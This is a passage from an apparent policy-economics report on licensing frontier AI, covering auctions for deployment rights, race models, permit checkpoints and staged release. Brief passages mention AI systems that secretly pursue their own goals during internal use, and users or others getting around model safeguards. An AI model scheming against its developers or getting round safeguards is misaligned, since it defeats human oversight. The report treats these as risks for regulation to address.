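The most optimistic developer is a likely winner. Suppose all three developers have a 0.6 chance of passing, but they estimate it at 0.4, 0.65 and 0.75. Their estimates are right on average. If the right does not go to another developer after a refusal, it is worth 100 times the chance of passing, minus 20 for building. The developers value it at 20, 45 and 55, so the third wins at a price just above 45, although the right is worth only 40. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is also a safety problem, since a developer may be optimistic because it has not looked hard for flaws. If approval comes first, test results replace these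 estimates before anyone bids.

The other likely winner is the developer with the least to lose. Zheng (2001), in *High Bids and Broke Winners*, analyses an auction in which bidders differ only in how much money they have. After the sale, the item turns out to be worth either a known sum or nothing. The winner can then pay its bid or declare bankruptcy, in which case it loses all its money but owes nothing more. A deployment right that depends on later approval closely resembles this item, because it is worth nothing if approval is refused.

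Suppose the right is worth 100 if the winner's system passes the safety review, which happens with probability 0.6, and nothing otherwise. The winner can pay after the review at no interest. Ignoring the cost of building, a developer with at least 60 of its own money will bid no more than 60, the right's expected value. A developer with only 30 can bid up to 80, because it then has a 0.6 chance of gaining 20 and a 0.4 chance of losing its 30, and so breaks even on average. A developer with only 6 can bid up to 96. The poorest developer therefore wins at a price far above the right's expected value, and goes bankrupt if the regulator refuses its system.

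Charging interest weakens this effect, because poorer bidders have to borrow more. The payoffs in Zheng's model imply that the richest bidders win once the interest rate exceeds the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. For a system with a 0.6 chance of passing, that threshold is 0.4/0.6, or 67% over the period of the loan, far more than an ordinary lender would charge. At a 0.9 chance of passing, it is only 11%. Cheap credit is therefore most dangerous when approval is most uncertain. Zheng wrote the paper to explain the C block sale, in which the winners bid almost three times as much per potential customer as in earlier sales.

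A government that offered small AI developers easy payment terms to widen competition could attract these bidders, who would also be the developers most desperate for approval. Stricter liability may not help. The economist Juan-José Ganuza finds that tougher liability standards can lead to worse choices of winner in procurement auctions, where the lowest price wins. A solvent firm asks a higher price to cover the damages it might have to pay, so a firm that could not pay them can undercut it. Ganuza considers two remedies, minimum assets for bidders and surety bonds, in which a third party such as an insurer promises to pay if the firm cannot.

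The auction's format also matters, although the advice on it is less certain. *Bidding into the Red* (Board, 2007) compares auctions in which the winner pays its own bid with auctions in which it pays the runner-up's. Paying the runner-up's bid leads to higher prices and more bankruptcies. The seller does better when winners pay their own bids if bankruptcy is very costly, but does better when they pay the runner-up's if the losing bidders can buy the bankrupt firm's assets. An AI regulator would probably want winners to pay their own bids, because a failing company that holds the weights of a dangerous model is hard to wind up safely.

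Laboratory results give reason for caution about such predictions. *Keeping Out Trojan Horses* (Onderstal and van der Veen, 2011) tested auctions in which bidders could go bankrupt. The theory predicted less aggressive bidding in an open auction with rising prices than in a sealed-bid auction, but the data strongly rejected this prediction. A government would be safer checking bidders' finances than relying on the auction format to keep out weak bidders.

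### Choosing who does the research

*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) is the closest formal analysis of choosing entrants before they build. It concerns research tournaments, in which several firms spend money competing for a sponsor's prize for the best innovation. The firms differ in ability, and the sponsor can limit how many take part. For a large class of such tournaments, the best number of firms is two.

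The contest formula from the previous section helps explain why. Suppose a sponsor wants 50 worth of research in total. With two equal contestants, the prize has to be 100. Each spends 25 and makes an expected profit of 25, which the sponsor can take back by charging 25 for entry, so the research costs the sponsor 50. With three contestants, a prize of 75 is enough for the same amount of research. Each now makes an expected profit of 8.3, and after entry fees the sponsor again pays 50. If each contestant also needs 5 to set up a laboratory, and the sponsor bears that cost through lower entry fees, two contestants cost the sponsor 60 and three cost it 65. A single contestant would have no rival and so no reason to spend anything.

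The sponsor must still find the two most capable firms, and Fullerton and McAfee show that ordinary auctions for entry generally fail to do this. A possible reason is that, under the contest formula, a contestant facing one equal rival expects a profit of a quarter of the prize, however capable the two are. A strong firm that expects a strong rival may therefore be willing to pay no more for entry than a weak firm that expects a weak one. Fullerton and McAfee propose selling entry through an all-pay auction, which selects the most capable firms whatever the source of the differences between them.

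The sponsor of a research tournament wants more research, whereas a safety regulator may want less of some kinds. The regulator also needs a system that passes a minimum standard, rather than simply the best one on offer. Selecting the most capable firms could also mean selecting those that can build the most dangerous systems. The finding that two entrants are enough does not always hold for licensing. With the original inputs in the AI example, approval first produces its highest surplus with two builders, at 44 compared with 40 for one and 33.6 for three. But with the cheap building and low pass rate in the last row of the table, a third builder adds 14.7 in expected value for a cost of 5, so three are better than two.

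A regulator can still choose how many builders there are, and select them before they spend, so it does not have to pay for a full field of rivals or depend on just one.

### Checking developers first and systems last

A hybrid regime could check the developers first, allocate the right conditionally, and approve the system last. The first check would examine the company, since there would be no finished system to test. The development licence that Anderljung and colleagues suggest could serve as this check. It might require a developer to guard against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. If rights were scarce, the regime could add Ganuza's financial checks. These checks could all happen before a developer commits to an expensive training run.

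Checking developers is useful even if it only puts them in a better order. Suppose developers A, B and C have chances of passing of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, building costs 20, and delay costs nothing. If the right goes to A, then B, then C, expected spending is 22.8 and the surplus is 74.4. If it goes to C, then B, then A, as it might if the least careful developer bid the most, spending rises to 39.6 and the surplus falls to 57.6. A random order gives an average surplus of 66.6. Compared with a lottery, a check that identified the best order would be worth up to 7.8, or 2.6 per developer.

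In the second step, the conditional allocation, the regulator could give two developers permission to build and keep a third in reserve. It would test both finished systems and give the deployment right to one that passed, drawing lots if both did. If both failed, the third developer would build. The table compares this hybrid with the two simple orders. The original inputs are a building cost of 20, a 0.6 chance of passing and no loss of value from delay. The alternative inputs are a building cost of 5, a 0.3 chance of passing and 80% of value kept per round.

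| Arrangement | Surplus, original inputs | Surplus, alternative inputs | Cost of refusal, original inputs | Cost of refusal, alternative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | 33.6 | 50.7 | 16 | 49 |
| Two builders, one in reserve | 50.4 | 50.8 | 24 | 56 |
| Allocation first | 62.4 | 46.8 | 44 | 69 |

With the original inputs, the hybrid recovers more than half of the surplus that approval first loses, and refusal costs the regulator only 8 more than under approval first. With the alternative inputs, it does as well as approval first and better than allocation first. It is a reasonable choice for a regulator that does not know the inputs, and at present no regulator of frontier AI knows them. Its main weakness is that both builders may have the same flaw. The regulator could reduce that risk by choosing developers that use different methods, even if one looks slightly weaker.

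The timing of payment affects who wants the right. This comparison assumes that A, B and C know their own chances of approval, and it leaves aside the value of waiting for a rival to fail. If developers must pay as soon as they receive the right, A can afford to bid 70 and B 40. If they pay only once the regulator approves their systems, A can bid about 78 and B about 67. Late payment narrows the gap from 30 to 11, so a much smaller overestimate of its chances would let B outbid A. Early payment is better at sorting developers by their chances of approval, but it leaves more money stranded if the regulator refuses approval. A moderate deposit, with the rest due on approval, would be a compromise.

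The terms of the right must also specify, before anyone builds, what happens after a refusal. In the original example, being able to pass the right on cuts the cost of refusal from 100 to 44 without changing the tests. A regulator could instead let a refused developer sell its right to a rival, but this would soften the penalty for failure. Pagnozzi and Saral, in *Auctions with Limited Liability through Default or Resale*, point out that bidders who can escape part of their losses may bid more aggressively, and the wrong bidder may win. If the right lapses and goes to the next developer in line, the refused developer gets nothing for it, so a developer that doubts its own system has less reason to bid.

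## How the date of a permit changes what developers spend

In the worked comparison above, each developer that built a system spent 20 on it, whatever the regulator did. Real developers choose how much to spend, how fast to spend it, and how to divide it between capability and safety, and the date they expect a permit affects all three choices. Developers have a reason to finish early if permits come as soon as a system is ready. A fixed date before which no permit can come gives them time for safety work, or for building something more capable. Several recent economic models of AI races help predict which they will do, but few include a regulator, so applying them to permits takes some inference.

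### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

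Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

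In an invented example, three equal firms can race for a prize of 100. Whoever wins, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and costs every firm 120. The winner's expected payoff is therefore 50 minus 60, or −10. A firm that stays out while the others race expects to lose 60, but if it joins, its one-in-three chance of winning cuts the expected loss to 43.3. Each firm therefore does better by joining if the others race, even though all three would be better off if nobody raced.

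Giving every firm more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms can use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, and the risk falls. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few developers. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down.

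The main limitation for licensing is that each firm in the model chooses its split once and cannot react to its rivals. The model therefore cannot show how developers would respond as a permit date approached.

### When rivals can pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises steadily at less than the maximum speed. Neither firm is in danger while both stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means always developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing together with the threshold.

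In the simplest version, the disaster risk above the threshold is a constant rate, λ. Let g be the speed of the threshold as a share of the maximum speed. Let α be the growth rate that a firm's own full-speed development adds to its profit, and β the rate that its rival's full-speed development subtracts. Two comparisons then decide the outcome:

- If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below this figure, pacing cannot last.
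- If one firm paces while the other races regardless, the pacing firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When λ is above this figure, slowing down pays even against a rival that never slows, so a permanent race cannot last.

Suppose α is 0.6 a year, β is 0.4 and g is 0.5. The two cutoffs for risk are then 10% and 30% a year. Below 10% the firms race, and above 30% they can pace but will not race forever. Between the cutoffs, either pattern sustains itself. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If safety research sped up so that g rose to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 5% and 15%, and firms could pace at lower levels of risk.

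Even a small penalty for slowing down can keep a race going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader could wait for its rival to catch up before racing again. Waiting would earn it 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races to avoid a 1.5% loss.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms see each other's systems only after deployment, because one firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the inputs above and a discount rate of 30% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag between development and deployment of up to about six months if the disaster risk is 12% a year, and up to nearly three years if the risk is 20%.

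A long, confidential safety review could therefore encourage racing, because rivals go longer without seeing what a developer has built. A regulator could offset this by telling rivals roughly how capable the submitted systems are. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could work inside companies and track their progress.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of a stop slowly, or trust is low, they may race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, learning sooner can do harm, because each firm then prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. A licensing rule that stopped both firms on the same date would avoid this problem if the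 regulator could enforce it.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan's model estimates how much faster rivals go. It covers a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each keep 5% of their computing power for safety research, choose a constant share for capability research, and use the rest to serve customers. Gan compares racing with a common rule that sets one capability research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff.

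| Arrangement | Computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but it gets the full improvement in its chance of winning. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole takeoff, by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference comes from the prize for winning, since a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

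Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing for capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. With these assumptions, the model yields 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. But if that chance is below about 12%, no reward for arriving early would make the labs race as fast as Gan assumes. The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers and what users gain from better systems, so it can't be used to determine whether 69 months would be the best length for society.

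The third row of the table may be the most realistic for a licensing regime, because few governments could hold back AI for years. In it, the labs develop more slowly throughout, taking an extra 12 months, while safety research continues. Finishing at full speed and then waiting a year for a permit would not have the same effect, because the model includes only danger that arises during the takeoff.

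The second row suggests what might happen if all approved developers had to wait until the same day to deploy, which would also remove the head start. Developers might still compete to have the most capable system on that day, so the effect would probably be much smaller than in the table.

In Gan's model, safety audits do not slow the race if they don't limit speed. Suppose auditors made every lab raise the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs would then raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1%. A real company could hardly stop serving customers, so the model probably overstates this response. Gan also concludes that the race would not be slowed by the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary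 agreement of September 2026 that provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

Restraint by one lab also achieves little. If one lab alone adopted the common rule's research share, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three labs.

### Minimum standards and waiting periods

A regulator can delay release by setting a standard that takes time to meet, or by making developers wait after they finish. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares these approaches in a model where two firms each choose when to release a system. Quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then slowly, and a better system does less harm. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market.

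A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, in the model's arbitrary units, when quality reaches 91% of its maximum. With two firms, each wants to release just before the other, which moves the date earlier until releasing first is worth no more than waiting and releasing second. They release at 0.38, when quality is 32%. The best date for society is 2.64, when quality reaches 93%.

A minimum standard of 93% leads both firms to release on that date. Neither can release before 2.64, and neither gains by waiting longer, since even a firm with no rival would want to release by then. A tax equal to the harm moves release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because the first firm to release still gets a larger share of the market.

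This result depends on the regulator knowing the right standard and on treating quality and safety as the same thing, so that more development always makes a system safer. But further work on a frontier system may add dangerous capabilities, as it does in Gan's model, so a standard for frontier AI would have to measure safety separately from quality.

Standards can also cost too much to meet. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider that sells to competing businesses. A minimum safety level raises safety investment, but a strict minimum cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

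Qi argues that a mandatory wait makes systems worse. Under such a rule, a firm announces that its system is ready, stops developing it during the review, and releases it after a fixed delay. According to Qi, firms would announce earlier to keep the same release date. With a delay of 0.19, they would announce at 0.19 instead of 0.38, and quality would fall from 32% to 17%.

This conclusion does not follow from Qi's own equations. A wait that is the same for everyone reduces the payoff from every announcement date by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which date is best. The firms would still announce at 0.38, with quality unchanged at 32%, but the wait would delay release until 0.57.

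Quality would fall if something else fixed the release date. Suppose a foreign rival that needs no permit is about to release at 0.38, and a developer wants to match it. Having to freeze its system 0.19 earlier for review would halve its development time. A government that issued permits only on set dates could create the same pressure. The government could relieve some of this pressure by letting developers fix safety flaws during the review and retesting the changes.

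### How players behave in a race

Models assume that firms calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward one step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, and unsafe moves made this more likely, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

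The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 players in 172 pairs. It supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players chose unsafe moves about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to take risks in a separate task did not predict their choices.

The exploratory result about falling behind, mentioned earlier, is fragile. When both players had just made safe moves, each step further behind multiplied a player's odds of an unsafe move by about 1.34. The p-value was 0.048, barely under the usual 0.05 cutoff, and it rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out each player's first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose unsafe moves, though not significantly so.

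The evidence that players copied each other is stronger. An opponent's unsafe move roughly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round, and this held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's previous move. If developers behave similarly, one that cuts corners to get its permit sooner could lead others to do the same. But the players had only a few pounds at stake, and no regulator could refuse them a permit.

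### What an early ruling saves

The earlier a regulator rules, the less developers have spent when it refuses. In the earlier example, a system costs 20 to build and has a 0.6 chance of passing. If the ruling comes at the end, expected stranded spending is 0.4 × 20, or 8 per developer. If the ruling comes after the developer has spent 5, it is 0.4 × 5, or 2, a saving of 6.

An early ruling also makes approval first much cheaper. Suppose three developers each spend 5, the regulator rules on all three projects, and only one developer whose project passes receives the right and spends the remaining 15. Expected spending falls from 60 to 29, and the surplus rises from 33.6 to 64.6. Allocation first would still do slightly better, with a surplus of 71.8 under the same early ruling, but its lead would shrink from 28.8 to 7.2.

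These figures assume that the early ruling is always right, although the regulator makes it before there is a finished system to test. Suppose it wrongly refuses a share e of the systems that would have passed, and wrongly clears a share m of those that would have failed. If the regulator still tests finished systems at the end, a wrong clearance wastes the remaining spending, and a wrong refusal loses a good system. Let p be the chance of passing, L the spending that remains after the ruling, and V the value of an approved system. The saving per developer is

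(1 − p)(1 − m)L − p·e·(V − L)

With p at 0.6, L at 15 and V at 100, this comes to 6 − 6m − 51e. Wrong refusals lose far more than wrong clearances, because they give up a system worth 100 to save 15. The table uses the same rate for both kinds of error. In the third column, a refused developer's right passes to rivals who could produce a net value of 56, as in the earlier example. In the last column, nobody tests the finished system, and each wrongly cleared system causes a net harm of 100.

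| Error rate | Final test kept | Final test kept, rivals in reserve | No final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7 | −3.7 |
| 15% | −2.6 | 2.5 | −8.6 |
| Rate at which the saving disappears | 10.5% | 25.6% | 6.2% |

An early ruling can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still save money if a final test follows and someone can replace a refused developer. Without a final test, the ruling has to be very accurate. If each wrongly cleared system did net harm of 1,000 instead of 100, a wrong clearance rate of only 1.5% would cancel the saving, even with no wrong refusals.

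Early rulings look better if finishing a system is itself risky. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that every finished system carries an expected harm of 5 from theft or misuse. A ruling that stops unsafe projects partway also avoids some of this harm. With a final test and no rivals in reserve, the error rate at which the benefit of ruling early disappears rises from 10.5% to about 14%.

But early rulings also encourage more developers to start. If the ruling comes at the end, the developer risks 20 for a 0.6 chance of success, so building pays only if approval is worth at least 33.3. If an accurate ruling comes after the first 5 is spent, building pays if approval is worth at least 23.3. Some of the extra projects would add to a race. A regulator that rules earlier may therefore reduce the money lost per project but increase the number of projects started.

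### A known delay and an unpredictable refusal

Developers can plan for a review that always takes six months. Suppose the right to deploy loses 10% of its value during the review, and the developer pays 6% interest on the 20 it has borrowed. Its expected profit falls from 40 to 32.8, so it still builds. It can postpone its largest computing bills, arrange a longer loan and schedule safety tests. It can also start training its next model while the regulator reviews this one, so a delay in deployment need not slow spending on capabilities.

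Unpredictable refusals do more damage. Suppose officials refuse half of the systems that meet the safety standard, for reasons no developer can foresee. The chance of approval then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and expected profit from 40 to 10.

Safety spending may fall more than capability spending. Suppose spending another 12 on safety would raise the chance of meeting the standard from 0.6 to 0.8. If every developer that meets the standard gets a permit, this adds 20 to the developer's expected revenue, so the work is worth doing. If officials refuse half of the developers that meet it, the work adds only 10, so the developer builds its system without it. The developer would gain more from finding out what the officials want, or from selling in countries they do not control.

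Financing also becomes more expensive. To break even on a loan of 20 before interest, a lender that is repaid only if the regulator approves the system must ask for 33.3 when the chance of approval is 0.6 and 66.7 when it is 0.3. By comparison, the six-month delay added only 1.2 to the developer's costs.

Uncertainty can also lead a developer to wait. Suppose the rules are equally likely to be lenient, with a 0.9 chance of approval, or strict, with a 0.1 chance, and the developer will learn which in a year. Building now has an expected profit of 30. Waiting lets the developer build only if the rules are lenient, when its expected profit would be 70. If delay reduces that profit by 10%, waiting has an expected profit of 31.5, slightly more than building now.

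Competition can reverse this choice. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will take the market during the year, waiting is worth only about 16, and the developer builds at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a similar problem using real options theory, which values the ability to postpone an investment. In its model, fear of a rival makes firms deploy dangerous AI early even when doing so has negative expected value.

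The order of approval and allocation therefore affects how developers respond to uncertain rules. A developer that already holds the only right to deploy can wait until the rules are clear, but the same uncertainty may not slow developers at all if they are still competing for that right.

### Release reviews in 2026

A US export ban in June 2026 is a clear example of an unpredictable refusal. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government then learned of a way around the safeguards and imposed the ban, which barred even some of Anthropic's own employees from using the model. Anthropic withdrew both models within days of the release, although it argued that the flaw did not justify such a strong response. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in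 government procurement law, accepted that officials needed discretion but criticised the lack of any meaningful process.

On the Monday after the order, shares in the company behind Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, rose by as much as 48%, and shares in its rival MiniMax rose by nearly 8%, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Fights to Bring Most Powerful AI Models Back Online*. These rises fit the idea that an unpredictable refusal in one country helps developers elsewhere. But they reflect what investors expect, and do not show that anyone spent more on AI in China or less in the United States.

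In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model so that researchers could develop new protections against its use for hacking (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the delay could be longer if safety and security had not progressed enough by January. In February, according to Qi, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist said at the time that holding back would not help if rivals carried on.

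The November delay shows that a developer can use a known period for safety work. But Anthropic chose both the delay and its purpose, and a developer waiting for a permit might use the same six weeks to work on its next model. Researchers would need companies' spending on capability and safety before and after a release review, and the same figures from similar companies that were not reviewed, to measure how reviews change investment.

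## Which stages need a permit, and whether to bundle them

An early ruling saves money, but it comes when the regulator knows least about the system. A government could require a permit at any of five points:

| Checkpoint | What the regulator can know | Harm that a refusal can still prevent | What the developer has spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's plans, security and computing power | All harm from the system, including theft | Research and preparation |
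| Before internal use | Results of the first tests on the finished weights | Misuse by staff, and damage the system does inside the company | Most of the training cost |
| Before limited release | Results of fuller tests, and how staff have used the system | Misuse by outsiders | Training and safety work |
| Before general release | What happened among selected users | Misuse by the wider public | All of the above, plus the limited release |
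| After a major change | A record of real use, and how the new version differs | Harm that the change adds | The cost of the change |

### What each checkpoint can catch

Only a permit before training can prevent every kind of harm. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations points out that a developer may build a dangerous system by accident and discover the danger only when testing it. By then, thieves could already steal the weights.

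Nobody can test a system before it exists, so regulators often use computing power as a rough guide to how capable it will be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this only as a first filter for identifying models that warrant notification and closer testing. The filter has since become less reliable. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That was the threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed.

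A permit before training therefore works best for things an inspector can check at that point, such as protection against theft and a plan for testing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, reports that security was also one reason for Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026. The company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, partly to better protect its weights.

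Once a model is trained, the developer's own staff are the first to use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that at this stage a system secretly pursuing its own goals could help build its successors, or a company could use its systems to gain great power undetected. They recommend that companies test their systems for scheming before internal use, limit which staff have access, and share the test results with government agencies.

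A permit for internal use would have to allow some use, because staff have to run a system to test it. It could allow tests on isolated computers while forbidding work on the next model. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule for itself. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, although safety research is exempt. It also wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. A regulator with inspectors inside the company could check this. The regulator would also need the power to order secure storage or deletion of the weights, because they would still exist after a permit was refused.

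Before limited release, the regulator can rely on longer tests, though these may understate what a system can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing during a test changes its measured capability. A developer could pass a test with a low limit and then sell the system to customers who let it use far more. The permit should therefore state how much computing the testers used.

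A limited release lets the developer see how people use the system outside a laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing. If the first users are a few thousand known customers, the developer can fix such failures before millions of people have access.

### How aviation divides permission

American aviation law splits permission to fly into four certificates. A manufacturer that wants to test a new design gets an experimental certificate, which allows flights under special restrictions. The type certificate approves the design but, as the textbook *Airworthiness* explains, does not by itself authorise anyone to operate an aircraft. The production certificate allows a factory to make copies of the design. The airworthiness certificate confirms that a single aircraft matches the approved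 design and is in a condition to fly safely.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the process in *How it Works* (2026). The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules the design must meet, including special conditions for unusual features. They then agree on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule. Flight tests come later, and the FAA issues the type certificate only after those tests.

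Two features of this system would suit AI. First, reviews for separate permits can overlap. Manufacturers apply for the type and production certificates at the start, and the FAA begins reviewing a factory's quality system while engineers are still designing the aircraft. Second, routine decisions need little extra review. After auditing a factory, the FAA issues airworthiness certificates for the aircraft built there "without further showing", according to the agency's page *Production Certificates*.

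For AI, the experimental certificate would correspond to a permit for limited testing, and the type certificate to approval of a model. The regulator would need to know that the developer serves the same version that passed, with its safeguards switched on. It wouldn't need to look for manufacturing defects, because copies of a model's weights are identical. An airworthiness certificate would correspond to approval of one particular use, such as an agent that can make payments from a bank's accounts.

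### One permit or several

A bundled permit gives developers and their lenders certainty early, and officials only one opportunity for delay. Five separate reviews of three months each would take 15 months if they ran one after another. Separate reviews also create more opportunities for error. If each review wrongly refuses 10% of safe systems, 90% of safe systems would pass one review but only 59% would pass all five.

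The drawback is that a bundled permit granted before training covers safe and unsafe systems alike. In the earlier example, a system costs 20 to build, has a 0.6 chance of being safe, and is worth 100 if it is. Suppose an unsafe system would do 100 of harm. A single permit before training then has an expected surplus of 60 − 40 − 20, or zero. If the regulator instead allows training but requires a second permit for release, based on a test that catches every unsafe system and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, the expected surplus is 54 − 20, or 34.

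More permits reduce this advantage if they add errors without catching anything new. With five such reviews after building, the surplus falls to 15.4. The choice depends on how much harm an unsafe system would do. The bundled permit is better for a harmless product, but one release test beats it if the harm exceeds 15, and five reviews beat it only if the harm exceeds about 61.

A government could also wait and make its single decision just before release. It would then be better informed, but it would not prevent theft or internal misuse before that point, which the earlier example put at an expected harm of 5 per system. That harm lowers the surplus from 34 to 29. Suppose a security check before training would prevent it but would wrongly turn away 10% of developers. The surplus would then be 0.9 × 34, or 30.6, which is slightly better than having no check. Each further permit is worth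 adding only if the harm it prevents exceeds the value lost through its mistakes and delays.

### A limited test, then a decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes the most direct economic case for staging. Its model has one developer and two periods. Nobody knows how much harm a system will do to people other than its users, and the developer is at least as optimistic about this as the regulator. Releasing the system to some users in the first period may reveal how harmful it is before the second begins.

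Economists often recommend taxing a company for the harm it does to others. If the developer and the regulator held the same beliefs about risk, a tax equal to the actual harm would lead the developer to make the best choices for society. But suppose users value a system at 100, the regulator expects it to cause 150 in harm, and the developer expects 50. The developer expects a tax bill of 50, so it releases the system.

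The regulator could base the tax on its own estimate of the harm. A high enough tax can stop a bad release by taking away all the revenue, but it doesn't lead developers to choose the right test size. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants to test on more people. To correct for this, the tax would have to vary with each developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't observe. If the regulator asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

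Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule reaches the best outcome without this information. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise allows only a test with a maximum number of users. In the second stage, it allows release or orders withdrawal based on the test results. Every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the one the regulator wants, so they all test on exactly the maximum number of users, whatever they believe.

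The size of the test depends on how quickly more users produce more information. In the model, the chance of learning how harmful the system is equals

(users/k)ᵃ, up to a maximum of 1

Here k is the number of users needed to guarantee an answer, and a is a number below 1 that makes each extra user less informative than the last. If k is 10,000 and a is 0.5, a test on 2,500 people, a quarter of k, has a 0.5 chance of giving an answer.

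Suppose a million people would eventually use the system. Knowing whether to release it is worth $10 per person on average, or $10 million in all. Each test user causes an expected $1,000 of harm, after subtracting the benefit of using the system. If both periods count equally, the results are:

| Test users | Chance of learning | Expected value of learning | Expected net harm | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
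| 400 | 20% | $2.0 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| 2,500 | 50% | $5.0 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 6,400 | 80% | $8.0 million | $6.4 million | $1.6 million |
| 10,000 | 100% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | 0 |

The best maximum is 2,500 users. A developer that expected only $500 of harm per user would choose 10,000 if the regulator let it.

This result depends above all on being able to reverse a release. If a release can't be withdrawn, the second stage has no purpose, and the best rule is to decide once, allowing release only when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. In the example, the regulator would then have to refuse even the test.

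The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users. This assumption fits scams or bad advice better than weapons, since one of 2,500 test users could do catastrophic damage. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out races and the possibility that a rival gains while the test runs. The argument against taxes applies to a simple tax per user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a more complex tax could match the two-stage rule by confiscating the revenue of any developer that departed from the best choices, but such a tax is close to a permit in practice.

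They also consider limited liability, under which a developer cannot pay more than it earns. A tax on actual harm then fails even when everyone agrees about the risks, while the two-stage rule still works.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

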